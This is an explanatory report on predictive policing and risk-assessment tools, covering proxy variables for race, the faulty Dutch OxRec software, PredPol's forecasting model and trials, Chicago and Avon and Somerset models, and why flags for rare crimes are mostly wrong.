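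1. A model that includes both race and postcode gives everyone in group A a score of 30% and everyone in group B a score of 20%. It gives postcode no weight, because postcode makes no difference once race is known.
2. The developer deletes race and fits the model again. East has 400 people from group A and 100 from group B, of whom police rearrest 140, or 28%. In West they rearrest 110 out of 500, or 22%.
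3. The new model therefore adds six points for living in East, although living there changes nothing. The average score is 26.8% in group A and 23.2% in group B, so more than a third of the original gap is still there.

Adding more proxies restores more of the gap. If officers patrol East more heavily, its residents will tend to have been stopped more often and first arrested at a younger age. Suppose postcode, stops and age at first arrest together predict a person's group correctly 95% of the time. The average scores would then be about 29% and 21%, nearly as far apart as if the model still included race.

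Removing every proxy would solve this, but it would also make the predictions less accurate. Most indicators carry information about both race and the individual. In both groups, someone with five convictions is more likely to be rearrested than someone with none. If the developer deletes convictions, the model loses a clue to race, but it also can't use them to tell those two people apart, so the first gets too low a score and the second too high. Most things in a police file differ between ethnic groups to some extent, and a tool without any of them would have little left to predict with. Bristol's experience fits this. Researchers at Cardiff University had warned that its indicators could act as proxies for poverty, and when many of those indicators disappeared, staff found the scores worse. The council kept no before-and-after figures, so this is only their impression.

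Developers can also remove race from the scores by including it while fitting the model, so that postcode cannot stand in for it, and then giving everyone the same value for race when using the tool. In the example, postcode keeps its weight of zero and everyone scores 25%, which underestimates the rearrest rate in group A and overestimates it in group B. Closing the gap in scores is an improvement if the difference in arrests comes from heavier policing, but a mistake if it reflects a difference in offending.

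### Criminal history, age and sex

The case for using criminal history is that it predicts well and concerns things the person did, and judges already consider it. A conviction also requires proof, or at least a guilty plea, unlike a stop or a rumour. But a criminal record reflects police attention as well as behaviour, especially for drug possession. Under the PSA, a single possession conviction adds a point to each of the three scores, including the one for violence.

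The objection applies less to some records than to others. The PSA counts convictions and pending charges but leaves out past stops and past arrests that ended without a conviction. The objection applies much more to West Yorkshire's Corvus system, which also uses arrests and police intelligence, neither of which a court has examined. The type of offence matters too, since a burglary conviction reflects the person's behaviour more, and police patrols less, than a possession conviction does. A developer could therefore keep burglary convictions, drop possession convictions, and measure how much accuracy the tool loses.

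Age is one of the best predictors, since recorded offending peaks in the late teens and early twenties and then falls. Its defenders can also argue that, unlike using race, using age treats people alike over a lifetime because everyone is young once. But youth raises a person's risk score, even though courts usually consider it a reason for leniency. In the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), being 22 or younger adds as many points to the new-arrest score as having been to prison. Whether this is fair depends partly on how the score is used. Counting age seems easier to defend when a judge is deciding how many court-date reminders to send a defendant than when the judge is deciding whether to jail them.

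Women reoffend less than men with similar records, so a tool that ignores sex will be based mostly on data about men and overstate the risk for women. OxRec, which Dutch probation officers used until 2026, includes sex. It adds up a weight for each indicator, and for violent reoffending it subtracts 1.364 if the person is a woman. In this type of model, that makes a woman's rate of violent reoffending about a quarter of that of an otherwise identical man. If he has a 20% chance of violently reoffending within two years, she has about 6%, so he is rated medium risk and she is rated low risk. Critics say the law should not treat a man as more dangerous because of what other men do. That is a serious objection, but the same reasoning would rule out age, and leaving sex out harms women whom the tool then wrongly rates as risky.

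### Income and neighbourhood in the Dutch probation tool

The arguments about poverty are clearest for OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool. Dutch probation officers used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024 when advising prosecutors and courts. Researchers at Oxford fitted it to data on 37,100 people held in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch version uses sex, age, length of detention, current and past convictions for violence, marital status, education, employment, income, a neighbourhood score, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems.

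The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid investigated the tool in 2025 and found that it had not worked as intended since its introduction in 2018. The software applied the formula for prisoners to people who were not in prison, and vice versa. When predicting reoffending of any kind, it also gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571. The inspectorate generated all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers and compared the software's results with those of the correct formula. For reoffending of any kind, the software put 21% of combinations in the wrong risk band, about two-thirds of them too low. For violent reoffending, it put 6% in the wrong band.

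The accompanying press release, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), gave the figure as about a quarter of recommendations. But the 21% is a share of possible combinations of answers, not of real people, because the simulation counted very rare combinations as much as common ones. It also comes from comparing the tool with its own design, not with who went on to reoffend. Part of the 21% isn't due to software error, because the correct formula in the comparison included migration background, which the probation service had deliberately left out to avoid discrimination.

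Seena Fazel, one of the tool's developers, told NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) that the developers had no part in the faulty software and that the inspectorate had overstated its effect. In his simulation of 100,000 people, the predicted risk changed by about one percentage point on average. The inspectorate found that the predicted risk of general reoffending was too low for 75% of combinations, by 4.9 points on average, and too high for the rest, by 6.2 points. Both findings could be right, because the inspectorate's errors largely cancel out to a net error of about two points, even though many individuals are in the wrong band.

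Some problems would have remained even if the software had worked perfectly. The Swedish data counted a person as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children. Eleven of the thirteen definitions differed in this way, but the weights were still based on the Swedish definitions. When the developers tested the tool on 15,401 Dutch people, its AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. It also predicted too much reoffending, so they scaled everyone's result down by the same factor without changing the Swedish weights.

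The original tool had two more indicators, severe mental illness (such as psychosis) and migration background. The Dutch data did not include mental illness, so the software treated everyone as if they had none, which makes the forecast too low for people who are severely mentally ill. Fazel thinks the effect is minimal, because no more than 3% of people in comparable groups have such a condition. For migration background, the developers gave every person 30.75% of the weight, because that was the share of the Swedish prisoners who had a migration background.

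The inspectorate criticises this and says the whole model should be refitted when an indicator is dropped. Refitting makes sense for mental illness, but for migration background it could shift weight onto the neighbourhood score, just as it moved six points onto the East postcode in the example above. OxRec's method at least avoids that shift, though people with a migration background will still score higher if more of them live in poor areas.

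The law professor Gijs van Dijck had raised this last problem in 2020, arguing that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. The minister replied that the score selected people by socio-economic status, not ethnicity. The probation service said that it never asked about ethnicity and that neighbourhood changed the forecast by only 0 to 2 percentage points on average. Neither reply answers the objection, because an indicator that measures poverty can still act as a proxy for ethnicity. If neighbourhood hardly affects the forecast, the service would lose little by dropping it.

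The better defence of using income and neighbourhood as indicators is that poverty predicts reoffending. In written answers published by Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, the government repeated that neighbourhood, income and education are statistically linked to it. A probation officer who knows that someone is in debt can also offer help, but the officer learns this from the interview and can act on it without putting it in a score that goes to a judge. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers income and neighbourhood likely proxies for race or nationality. It accepts them only under strict conditions, for instance that they substantially improve the forecast and that no reasonable alternative exists. The probation service had never compared the tool's accuracy with and without these indicators, though this would be fairly easy with seven years of its own data.

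The Dutch probation service suspended OxRec on 12 February 2026. According to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), officers would rely on the RISC questionnaire and a colleague's second opinion in the meantime, and the service would examine the two disputed indicators before bringing the tool back. The ministry also said nobody can now tell whether the errors changed any advice to a court, because officers had always combined the score with their own judgement.

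## How place-based forecasts are computed and how often they are right

Place-based tools use past incidents to rank the cells of a map by how likely each is to have the next one. The simplest method counts last month's incidents in each cell. But cell borders are arbitrary, so three burglaries around one crossroads may fall into three different cells, and none of those cells will stand out.

### Density maps

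Kernel density estimation avoids this problem. The program places a smooth hump over the location of each past incident, highest at the exact spot and sloping to zero some distance away. It then adds the heights of the humps at each point on the map. The three humps around the crossroads overlap, so the total there is high. The police patrol the points with the highest totals.

Whoever makes a density map must choose how widely to spread each recorded crime over the surrounding area and how far back the data go, often several weeks. A narrow spread produces a map of where crime has already happened, while a wide one blurs a high-crime street into the quiet streets around it. A plain density map gives last night's burglary the same weight as one from a month ago, although some newer versions give recent incidents more weight.

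### The aftershock model

PredPol (the company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021) builds timing into the forecast. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the formula for a box 150 metres square:

expected crimes per day = background rate + the sum, over past incidents in the box, of θω × exp(−ω × days since the incident)

The background rate is how much crime the box normally has. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime directly sets off, and ω controls how quickly that effect fades.

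Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.1 crimes a day, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.2. It had one burglary 2 days ago and another 10 days ago.

- The burglary 2 days ago adds 0.3 × 0.2 × exp(−0.4) = 0.040.
- The burglary 10 days ago adds 0.3 × 0.2 × exp(−2) = 0.008.
- The total is 0.1 + 0.040 + 0.008 = 0.148 crimes a day, or about a 14% chance of at least one crime in the next 24 hours.

If nothing else happens for a week, the rate falls back to 0.112.

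Nobody knows which crimes are aftershocks, so the program estimates the probabilities. If a new burglary happened in this box today, the program would treat it as 67% likely to be a background crime (0.1 out of 0.148), 27% likely to follow from the burglary 2 days ago and 5% likely to follow from the older one. It calculates these probabilities for every crime of the past 365 days, uses them to recalculate the background rates, θ and ω, and repeats both steps until the values stabilize. In the trials, the software did this every morning at 4 a.m. and mapped the 20 highest-ranked boxes for each shift.

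The boxes mostly stay in the same places, although the earthquake comparison suggests that they move around the city to follow recent crime. A box with a background rate of 0.16 and no recent crime would outrank the one in the example. In one Los Angeles division, 97% of the software's boxes were in the same place the next day, and 62% still were after 30 days. For boxes that a human analyst picked, the figures were 27% and 3%.

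### What the software uses and leaves out

The model has no data on race, income, weather, named offenders or where officers have been. If burglaries stop in a box because a patrol car was parked there all week, the model treats this as a fall in risk. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) points out that such a model predicts recorded crime.

The incidents fed into the software depend on the customer. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) found that police departments' data feeds also included incidents recorded by officers, although the company's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told reporters that it used crimes "as reported to the police by the victims themselves". Four departments used the software to predict drug crimes, against the company's advice. One of them, in Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 drug predictions,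 and its police chief did not recall any advice against using the software this way. Nearly every department also grouped different crimes together. Grass Valley, California, combined assaults and weapons offences with commercial burglaries and car accidents.

Other place-based tools use more than crime records. Risk terrain modelling, from Rutgers University, matches crimes to land use. In Newark, New Jersey, it showed that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots, and local groups used the results to decide which lots to build on or turn into well-lit green spaces.

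### Tests against human analysts

Mohler and colleagues compared the aftershock model with police crime analysts in Kent, England, and in Los Angeles. Each day the software and an analyst separately picked 20 boxes per 12-hour shift. To stop patrols from affecting the result, the researchers counted only crimes on days when officers did not have the map being evaluated. A crime counted as a success if it fell inside a box during the right shift. The share of crimes that did so is the forecast's recall, which researchers on place-based tools usually call the hit rate.

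| Share of crimes inside the boxes | Software | Analyst | Count of past 7 days | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Southwest division, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

The software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts, who did no better than a simple count of the past week's crimes. It also saved labour, since the Kent analyst spent three or four hours a day choosing boxes, mostly by researching where known offenders lived and spent time. Two of the researchers had founded PredPol and three more sat on its advisory board, but the method was sound, and in Kent the software and the analyst made forecasts for the same days.

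A weekly count is a weak comparison, though. The software had a year of data, and most of its boxes hardly moved from week to week, so the obvious comparison is a count of crimes over the same year, which the trial did not include. Other studies add a little evidence. *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling* (2018) tested an aftershock model on four weeks of crime in part of Bogotá, where it captured more crimes than a plain density map. Semsar and colleagues found a similar short-term advantage in a simulation of Baltimore. The model is likely somewhat better than simple methods, but probably by less than the comparison with analysts suggests.

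### The count in Plainfield

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined how many of the software's predictions came true. Its reporters could do this for only one place, Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of 54,000 that had kept records of when officers visited the predicted places. The police said they had hardly used the software, and officers had visited only 129 of the 23,760 predicted places during the relevant shift. This made Plainfield a good test, since patrols could not have prevented many of the predicted crimes.

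Between late February and mid-December 2018, fewer than 100 of the remaining 23,631 predictions matched a reported crime of the right type, in the right place, during the right shift, a precision below 0.5%. Precision was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that the reporters used boxes 600 feet wide, wider than the company's boxes of about 500 feet, to allow for errors in addresses.

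These numbers are so low partly because the software made so many predictions. It issued 10,141 burglary predictions in a period when residents reported 116 burglaries, so even a perfect forecaster who made that many predictions would have been right only about 1% of the time. The Markup also reports recall, the share of crimes that the predictions matched, which was much higher. The predictions matched 34 of the 336 relevant crimes, or 10%, about the same as the software's result in Maidstone.

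Precision was also low in Maidstone, although the researchers did not calculate it. Twenty boxes on each of two shifts for 58 days makes 2,320 boxes, and 60 crimes occurred in them, so at most about 2.6% of the boxes contained a crime. In Los Angeles the figure was about 1%.

The Markup concluded that the software did slightly better than throwing darts at a map, which is fair for burglary but understates its accuracy for robbery. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so a 600-foot box placed at random would have contained a burglary during a given shift about 0.04% of the time, and a robbery or aggravated assault about 0.05% of the time. The software was therefore two or three times better than chance for burglary and more than ten times better for robbery and assault. But any patrol officer who knew the town would also have beaten chance, and the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote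 that her officers thought they could make similar predictions themselves.

### A Chicago model with an AUC near 0.9

In 2022 a University of Chicago team published a model that seemed far more accurate. It divides the city into cells about 1,000 feet wide and keeps only the 2,205 where crime is reasonably common. The aftershock formula above uses only a box's own history, but this model learns, for each pair of cells, whether crimes in one tend to precede crimes in the other after a certain delay. This gives up to 2.6 billion links, and the model combines the useful ones to predict, a week ahead, whether a cell will have a violent crime, or a property crime, on a particular day. The team reported an AUC of 0.87 for each type of crime in Chicago, and nearly 0.9 on average.

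Each cell had its own AUC, so an AUC of 0.9 measures how well the model separates a cell's days with crime from its days without. It doesn't measure which cells are worse than others, which is mostly what a police commander wants to know. It is also not the share of predictions that come true, which the team reported as 43% for property crime and 46% for violent crime.

The definition of a hit matters even more. The team counted a prediction as correct if a crime happened on the predicted day, the day before or the day after. A typical cell had property crime on about 7% of days, so a random prediction would have been right about 20% of the time.

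| | Maidstone trial | Plainfield count | Chicago model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of cell | 150 m | 150 m (counted as 180 m) | 300 m |
| Time window | 12 hours | 11 hours 15 minutes | 3 days |
| What counts as a hit | Any of four property crimes | The exact type predicted | Any crime in a broad category |
| Chance that a random guess is right | 0.03% | About 0.04% | About 20% |
| Precision | At most about 2.6% | Under 0.5% | 43–46% |
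| Recall | 9.8% | 10% | 78% |

Most of the gap between 0.5% and 45% comes from differences in the rows above it. For example, when The Markup's reporters counted any type of crime as a hit, the share of Plainfield predictions that came true rose to 18%. But a forecast that some property crime will happen within a few blocks over three days is much less useful to an officer choosing where to park tonight. Law professor Andrew Ferguson thought even the 12-hour window was too long, telling The Markup that the software was supposed to put officers in the right place at the right time.

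The Chicago model has better evidence than its AUC. In 2017 the US National Institute of Justice held a contest to predict crime in Portland, Oregon, and scored entries on how much crime they captured in a small area. The Chicago model beat the best entry in 119 of 120 categories. But the contestants forecast crimes that had not happened yet, while the Chicago team ran its model years later on data that were already public, which makes it easier to find settings that work. No police force appears to have tried the model in the field.

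### Which neighbourhoods the software picked

In 2021 The Markup and Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 police agencies, which they had found on an unsecured server. It was the first independent study of the software's actual output. An earlier study by Lum and Isaac had run the published algorithm on drug crimes in Oakland, where PredPol's predictions were not in use. The Markup and Gizmodo ranked each jurisdiction's census block groups, which typically have 600 to 3,000 residents, by number of predictions and compared the top 5% with the jurisdiction as a whole (The Markup, 2021).

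In 32 of the 38 places, the most-targeted areas had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction overall. They had a higher share of households earning under $45,000 in 27 places and a higher share of white residents in 8. One area of Jacksonville, Texas, with 1,810 residents, received 12,187 predictions in less than two years. The company said the city had mistakenly set up too many shifts, so it was getting repeat predictions.

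The pattern was common but weak. Across all block groups, the number of predictions had a typical correlation of 0.16 with the Black share of residents and −0.26 with the white share, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Ten places did not fit the pattern, in some cases because the software had picked out shopping-centre car parks in wealthy white areas. Measuring by block group may also understate the disparity, since block groups are much larger than the prediction boxes. In 36 of the 46 mostly white block groups with stable populations that the reporters examined, predictions fell most often on blocks with a higher share of Black or Latino residents.

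MacDonald replied that the analysis used erroneous and incomplete data, though the reporters had already removed the predictions from outside contract dates that he objected to. He also said that the software had no demographic information, and that areas with more boxes had them because residents there reported more crime. This may well explain much of the pattern, but it is incomplete because officers also supplied incidents to the software. The Markup compared predictions with population, not with recorded crime, so its figures show who would have seen more of the police if officers had followed the map, but not whether any neighbourhood got more boxes than its crime record would imply.

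The founders knew about the disparity. A 2018 paper by a team that one of them led found that in Indianapolis, the algorithm would have directed two to four times as much patrol at Latino residents as at white residents, and 1.5 to 2.5 times as much at Black residents. The team devised a version that spread patrols more evenly but was somewhat less accurate. The company did not adopt it, and MacDonald said this version would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. HunchLab, a competitor, accepted the trade-off and evened out the number of predictions per neighbourhood.

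The Chicago team found a different kind of inequality when it simulated a 10% rise in crime. Predicted arrests rose by about 15% in well-off areas and fell by more than 30% elsewhere, possibly because police moved to protect the wealthier areas. The team had no data on where officers were, so this explanation is a guess, but poor neighbourhoods can suffer from too little police help as well as too much police attention.

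### Whether the patrols reduced crime

A forecast can be accurate without preventing any crime. The best-known evidence that PredPol prevented crime comes from the same study by Mohler and colleagues. In three Los Angeles divisions between 2011 and 2013, a random draw each day decided whether officers got the software's map or the analyst's. The maps looked identical, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. They were instructed to "get in the box" when they had time. The trial covered 510 days across the three divisions.

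The main result was an estimated 7.4% reduction in crime. The researchers related the number of crimes in a division each day to the minutes that officers spent in the boxes. On days with the software's map, every 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week than the estimated 58 with no patrols in the boxes. The effect for the analysts' maps was about half as large and not statistically significant.

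This evidence is weaker than it appears because the random draw decided which map officers got but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers have spare time when few calls come in, and those are probably also the days with less crime. Crime would then be lower when patrol time was higher, even if the patrols had no effect. Both maps have this problem, so the difference between them is a fairer test. That difference was about 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes of patrol, with a margin of error of about 1.3.

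The raw totals were also similar. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 of the relevant crimes over 62 days with the software's map and 347 over 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood they recorded 8.7 a day with the software and 8.9 with the analyst. The trial didn't show that the software cut crime more than the analysts' maps did, but it was so small that an effect of a few per cent could easily have gone unnoticed.

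The US Justice Department's evidence site, CrimeSolutions, wrongly describes the 7.4% as a significant reduction compared with patrols based on the analysts' predictions. The comparison in the study was with no patrols in the boxes.

There is better evidence for hot spots policing in general. Mohler and colleagues describe an experiment in Philadelphia that chose 120 hot spots using weighted counts of crimes over three years, then sent foot patrols to half of them for 16 hours a day, five days a week. Crime was 23% lower in the patrolled half than in the other half. The boxes in Los Angeles got an average of 31 minutes of police time a day. The time officers spend in a place may well matter more than the formula used to pick it.

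### Why Kent and Los Angeles stopped

Kent Police began using PredPol in December 2012, after loading in five years of crime records and three years of reports of antisocial behaviour. It cost about as much a year as two police officers, according to KentOnline. The local press credited it with a 6% fall in street violence during a four-month trial, but crime can easily change by that much in a few months without new software. When the force dropped it, Superintendent Phillips said the software had a good record of predicting where crimes were likely to happen, but that it was harder to show that the force had used this information to reduce crime. In the BBC's *Kent Police stop using crime predicting software*, he also said that a new policing model had led the force to look at alternatives.

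The Los Angeles police used PredPol for longer and had the same difficulty measuring its effect. In March 2019 the force's inspector general reported that its data were inadequate to determine the effect of specific programmes on crime, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. Officers' logs showed visits of under a minute at most predicted locations and of more than an hour at some. The police chief, Michel Moore, ended the programme in April 2020. BuzzFeed News reported that his memo attributed the decision to the city's finances during the pandemic, not to activists' objections. In The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020), he said that the hundreds of thousands of dollars spent on it could go to more central work. Cost was a natural reason to drop a product whose benefits nobody could measure,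 though it was probably also easier to cite than bias.

Plainfield paid $20,500 for its first year and $15,500 for the second. Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police thought the money might have been better spent on a summer mentoring programme. The company's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who recalled a restaurant robbery ten feet from a predicted spot. With about 80 predictions a day, a few were bound to fall near a crime by chance.

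Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol software, Resource Router. It said it had not bought the crime-prediction code, which it may not have needed because it had owned HunchLab since 2018.

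## Why most people flagged for rare crimes are flagged wrongly

In Plainfield, PredPol's burglary predictions almost never came true, partly because few burglaries happen in any one box during a shift. Forecasts about people have the same problem when the crime is rare. Suppose a tool flags 60% of the people who will commit an offence and 10% of the people who will not, and an agency uses it to predict four offences, some common and some rare, among 10,000 people.

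| Share who will offend | Future offenders flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,800 | 700 | 72% |
| 10% | 600 | 900 | 40% |
| 2% | 120 | 980 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 999 | 0.6% |

The tool separates offenders from others equally well in every row, and only the base rate changes. When offenders are rare, nearly all of the 10,000 people will not offend, so wrongly flagging a tenth of those who won't means flagging many people.

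### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much likelier a flag is for a future offender than for anyone else. It equals recall divided by the false positive rate, so for this tool it is 60% divided by 10%, or 6. The rule that links it to precision uses odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds of offending after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

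At a base rate of 10%, the odds before the flag are 1 to 9. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 6 gives 6 to 9, so 6 of every 15 flagged people, or 40%, will offend. At a base rate of 2%, the odds rise from 2 to 98 to 12 to 98, so about 11% of flagged people will offend. A flag is right more often than not only if the likelihood ratio is larger than the odds against offending, which means more than 9 at a base rate of 10% and more than 99 at a base rate of 1%.

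The same rule applies to single indicators. The Government Office for Science's *Current evidence around the cause of violence-fixated individuals* (2026), a note of an expert meeting, cites an FBI study in which 25% of active shooters had a diagnosed mental illness. The FBI researchers warned against using this as a predictor, because mental illness is common in the general population. If 20% of other people had a diagnosis, the likelihood ratio would be 1.25, and a diagnosis would barely change the odds that someone was an active shooter.

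### Violence before trial

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applied the rule to American tools that courts consult when deciding whom to detain before trial. Its data covered 4,743 Broward County defendants with COMPAS scores. COMPAS had flagged 39.6% of those later rearrested for violence and 9.2% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. Because 17.3% of the defendants were rearrested for violence, 47% of the flags were correct.

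That base rate is high because it comes from a broad definition of violent reoffending. In most US jurisdictions, police arrest only 2% to 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before trial. Pollanen applied the same likelihood ratio to those rates.

| Base rate | Precision | Ratio needed to be right half the time | People detained per violent offence prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.3% | 47% | 4.8 | 2.1 |
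| 5% | 18% | 19 | 5.5 |
| 3% | 12% | 32 | 8.5 |
| 2% | 8% | 49 | 12.5 |

The last column is 1 divided by the precision. It assumes that detention prevents the offence and that each offender would have committed only one.

At base rates of 2% to 5%, a tool needs a likelihood ratio far above the 2 to 6 that Pollanen gives for existing tools if half of its flags are to be correct. The evidence for that range is thin. Pollanen measured the ratio for COMPAS directly but estimated the others from the tools' AUCs. For example, DeMichele and colleagues (2018) found that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) had an AUC of 0.64 to 0.66 for violence in Kentucky, in a study funded by the PSA's developer.

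The table also assumes that the likelihood ratio stays at 4.3 for rarer, more serious outcomes, which the Broward data cannot confirm. An agency can usually raise the ratio by setting a stricter threshold, but Pollanen notes that with an AUC around 0.65, a threshold strict enough to reach 50% precision would flag hardly anyone and miss most of the people who go on to be violent.

Recalibrating the scores, or adjusting them so that the stated probabilities match what happened, does not reduce wrong flags either. It changes the numbers but leaves people in the same order, so the same people stay above the threshold. It can make the label less misleading, though. Pollanen wants reports to judges to state that a "high violence risk" flag is right about one time in nine.

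A 12% risk of violence is four times the average in a group with a 3% base rate, and some judges might reasonably call that high. Whether it justifies jail is a legal and moral question. US federal law requires "clear and convincing evidence" that no conditions of release would keep the public safe, and federal judges surveyed by McCauliff (1982) put that standard at about 75% certainty. But a judge could be very sure that someone is dangerous without thinking they will probably attack somebody. Pollanen accepts that comparing the 12% risk with the 75% standard is only an analogy. The same arithmetic applies to judges who use no tool, so it is not an argument for relying on hunches.

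### Groups that police watch more closely

Pollanen also argues that heavy policing makes flags less reliable. Many tools count entries on a person's record, such as arrests and pending charges. Where police stop and arrest more people, more people who will never be violent have these entries, so a long record becomes a weaker sign of danger.

Pollanen illustrates this with two invented groups in which 3% of people will be violent. The tool checks ten yes-or-no risk markers and flags anyone who has enough of them. Each marker applies to 68% of future offenders in both groups. Among everyone else, it applies to 15% of people in the lightly policed group and 35% in the heavily policed one. The tool finds 62.4% of the future offenders in each group. But it wrongly flags 1.1% of everyone else in the lightly policed group and 14.8% in the heavily policed group. As a result, 64% of the people flagged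 in the lightly policed group are future offenders, compared with 11% in the heavily policed group.

The size of that gap depends on assuming that heavier policing adds markers only to people who will not offend. In reality, future offenders would collect more markers too. When Pollanen raises the figure for future offenders in the heavily policed group from 68% to 75%, the gap in precision narrows from about sixfold to fivefold. But that increase is small compared with the jump from 15% to 35% among people who will not offend.

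A simpler example with a more generous assumption gives a smaller gap. Suppose the only marker is having three or more arrests.

- In the lightly policed group, 60% of future offenders and 10% of other people have it. The likelihood ratio is 6, and at a 3% base rate the precision is 16%.
- In the heavily policed group, 90% of future offenders and 30% of other people have it. The likelihood ratio is 3, and the precision is 8%.

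The flag is still less reliable in the heavily policed group, but the gap is now twofold. Heavy policing also makes a short record more informative. Only 10% of future offenders in the heavily policed group lack the marker, compared with 70% in the rest of the population, so a person in that group without three arrests is very unlikely to be violent. A court using the tool to choose whom to release would therefore do better in that group, though a court using it to choose whom to detain would do worse.

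Arrest data can make flags look more accurate than they are. If closer policing makes an arrest for violence more likely, a heavily policed group will have a higher recorded rate of violence, and more of its flags will be counted as correct.

Pollanen's evidence from Broward does not show how large the effect is. Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants, and their false positive rate for violence was 2.9 times as high (14.2% against 4.9%). This fits the theory, which predicts that false positives rise faster than the number of risk factors. But a tool with a cut-off will often produce this pattern when one group scores higher on average, whatever the reason. Pollanen also gives no precision figures by race, although the argument is about precision. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured its strength in a tool that courts use.

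### Avon and Somerset's performance records

Avon and Somerset Police built at least 23 predictive models, including ones for burglary, failing to appear in court, going missing and becoming a victim of domestic abuse. In response to records requests, the force gave Wilding and Burgess more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 models from 2017 to 2024. The reporters passed them to Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms. Eticas concluded that most of the models had low precision, and that some showed "genuinely poor predictive performance". Several models' performance scores also changed sharply over time, which Eticas considered unusual for well-run models.

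The burglary model had a precision below 10% for more than three years. That alone doesn't show that the model was bad. If 5% of the people it scored went on to commit burglary, a precision of 9% would mean a likelihood ratio of about 2, which is poor. If only 0.5% did, the ratio would be about 20, much better than that of COMPAS. But in either case, an officer who treated everyone on the list as a burglar would have been wrong more than nine times out of ten.

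The force says it never deployed the burglary model, and that an automated audit kept scoring it because nobody had deleted an old file. This is possible, but a 2020 opinion piece in the Bristol Cable, *Cops need to come clean on predictive policing of 250,000 people*, had given the public a different account, listing burglary first among the offences for which the force's software calculated a person's risk. The listing doesn't prove that officers ever acted on the burglary scores.

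Avon and Somerset Police's figures for violent offending look much better. For 2025, the force reported that one model of violent offenders had a precision of 72.5%, a recall of 37.6% and an accuracy of 97.1%. The precision and recall are close to those of the Offender Management App (about 75% and 33%). The violence model's three figures imply a base rate of about 4% and a likelihood ratio of about 66, which is 15 times that of COMPAS.

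Part of the difference may come from who gets a score. COMPAS has to tell defendants apart, while the force's model may cover many people with only a slight link to an offence, who are easy to rule out. There may also be a problem with the force's figures. It reported a Matthews correlation coefficient (a single number that summarises all of a model's errors) of 0.72. This coefficient can never be higher than the square root of precision times recall, which here is 0.52, so either one of the numbers is wrong or they come from different tests.

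Two models for predicting victims of violence had even less believable results, with precision above 95% and recall above 94%. Nobody can predict that accurately who will be attacked. When a model appears to, it is usually because its test data contained information recorded after the event.

The force also has a "bias check app", which compares the average scores of white people and people of colour and reported "no significant difference between the two". But groups with the same average score can be flagged at very different rates. Suppose everyone in one group scores 20, while in another 10% score 90 and the rest score about 12. Both groups average about 20, but a threshold of 50 flags nobody in the first group and 10% of the second. Eticas called the lack of more detailed tests by ethnicity, sex and social class "a significant omission". A proper test would compare false positive rates,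 recall and precision between groups, which the force could do with data it already holds.

Avon and Somerset Police says on its website that it monitors its models regularly and turns them off when appropriate. In 2026, the force told Wilding and Burgess that it was looking for an independent party to review them. According to Statewatch, as of August 2026 the Probable Futures project still listed the force's Qlik Sense software as a tool for predicting risk, while the force described it as mainly a way to visualise demand and trends.

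### The homicide-prediction project

In April 2025 Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice project to predict who would kill, which the press called a "murder prediction" tool. Greater Manchester Police had agreed to share data on 100,000 to 500,000 people, including victims and witnesses as well as suspects. The documents mentioned "future operationalisation", but the ministry replied that the project was only research. By then it had renamed the Homicide Prediction Project "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment", according to Computing's *Government’s 'murder prediction' tool is based on ‘racist’ data*.

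Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues studied 274,811 people in England and Wales who had a conviction and a completed OASys assessment before 2015. They used more than 1,500 variables to predict who would be convicted of serious violence over the next nine years. The ministry published the results in December 2025 as *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service*.

Because England and Wales have only about 600 homicides a year, the researchers also counted other violent offences that caused death or serious harm, which brought the total to over 4,600 convictions a year. Only 4.5% of the men and 1.9% of the women went on to commit one of these offences. If homicides made up the same share of this group's offences as they do nationally, the base rate for homicide would be about 0.5% over nine years. With a likelihood ratio of 5, a tool would then be right about roughly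 3% of the people it flagged.

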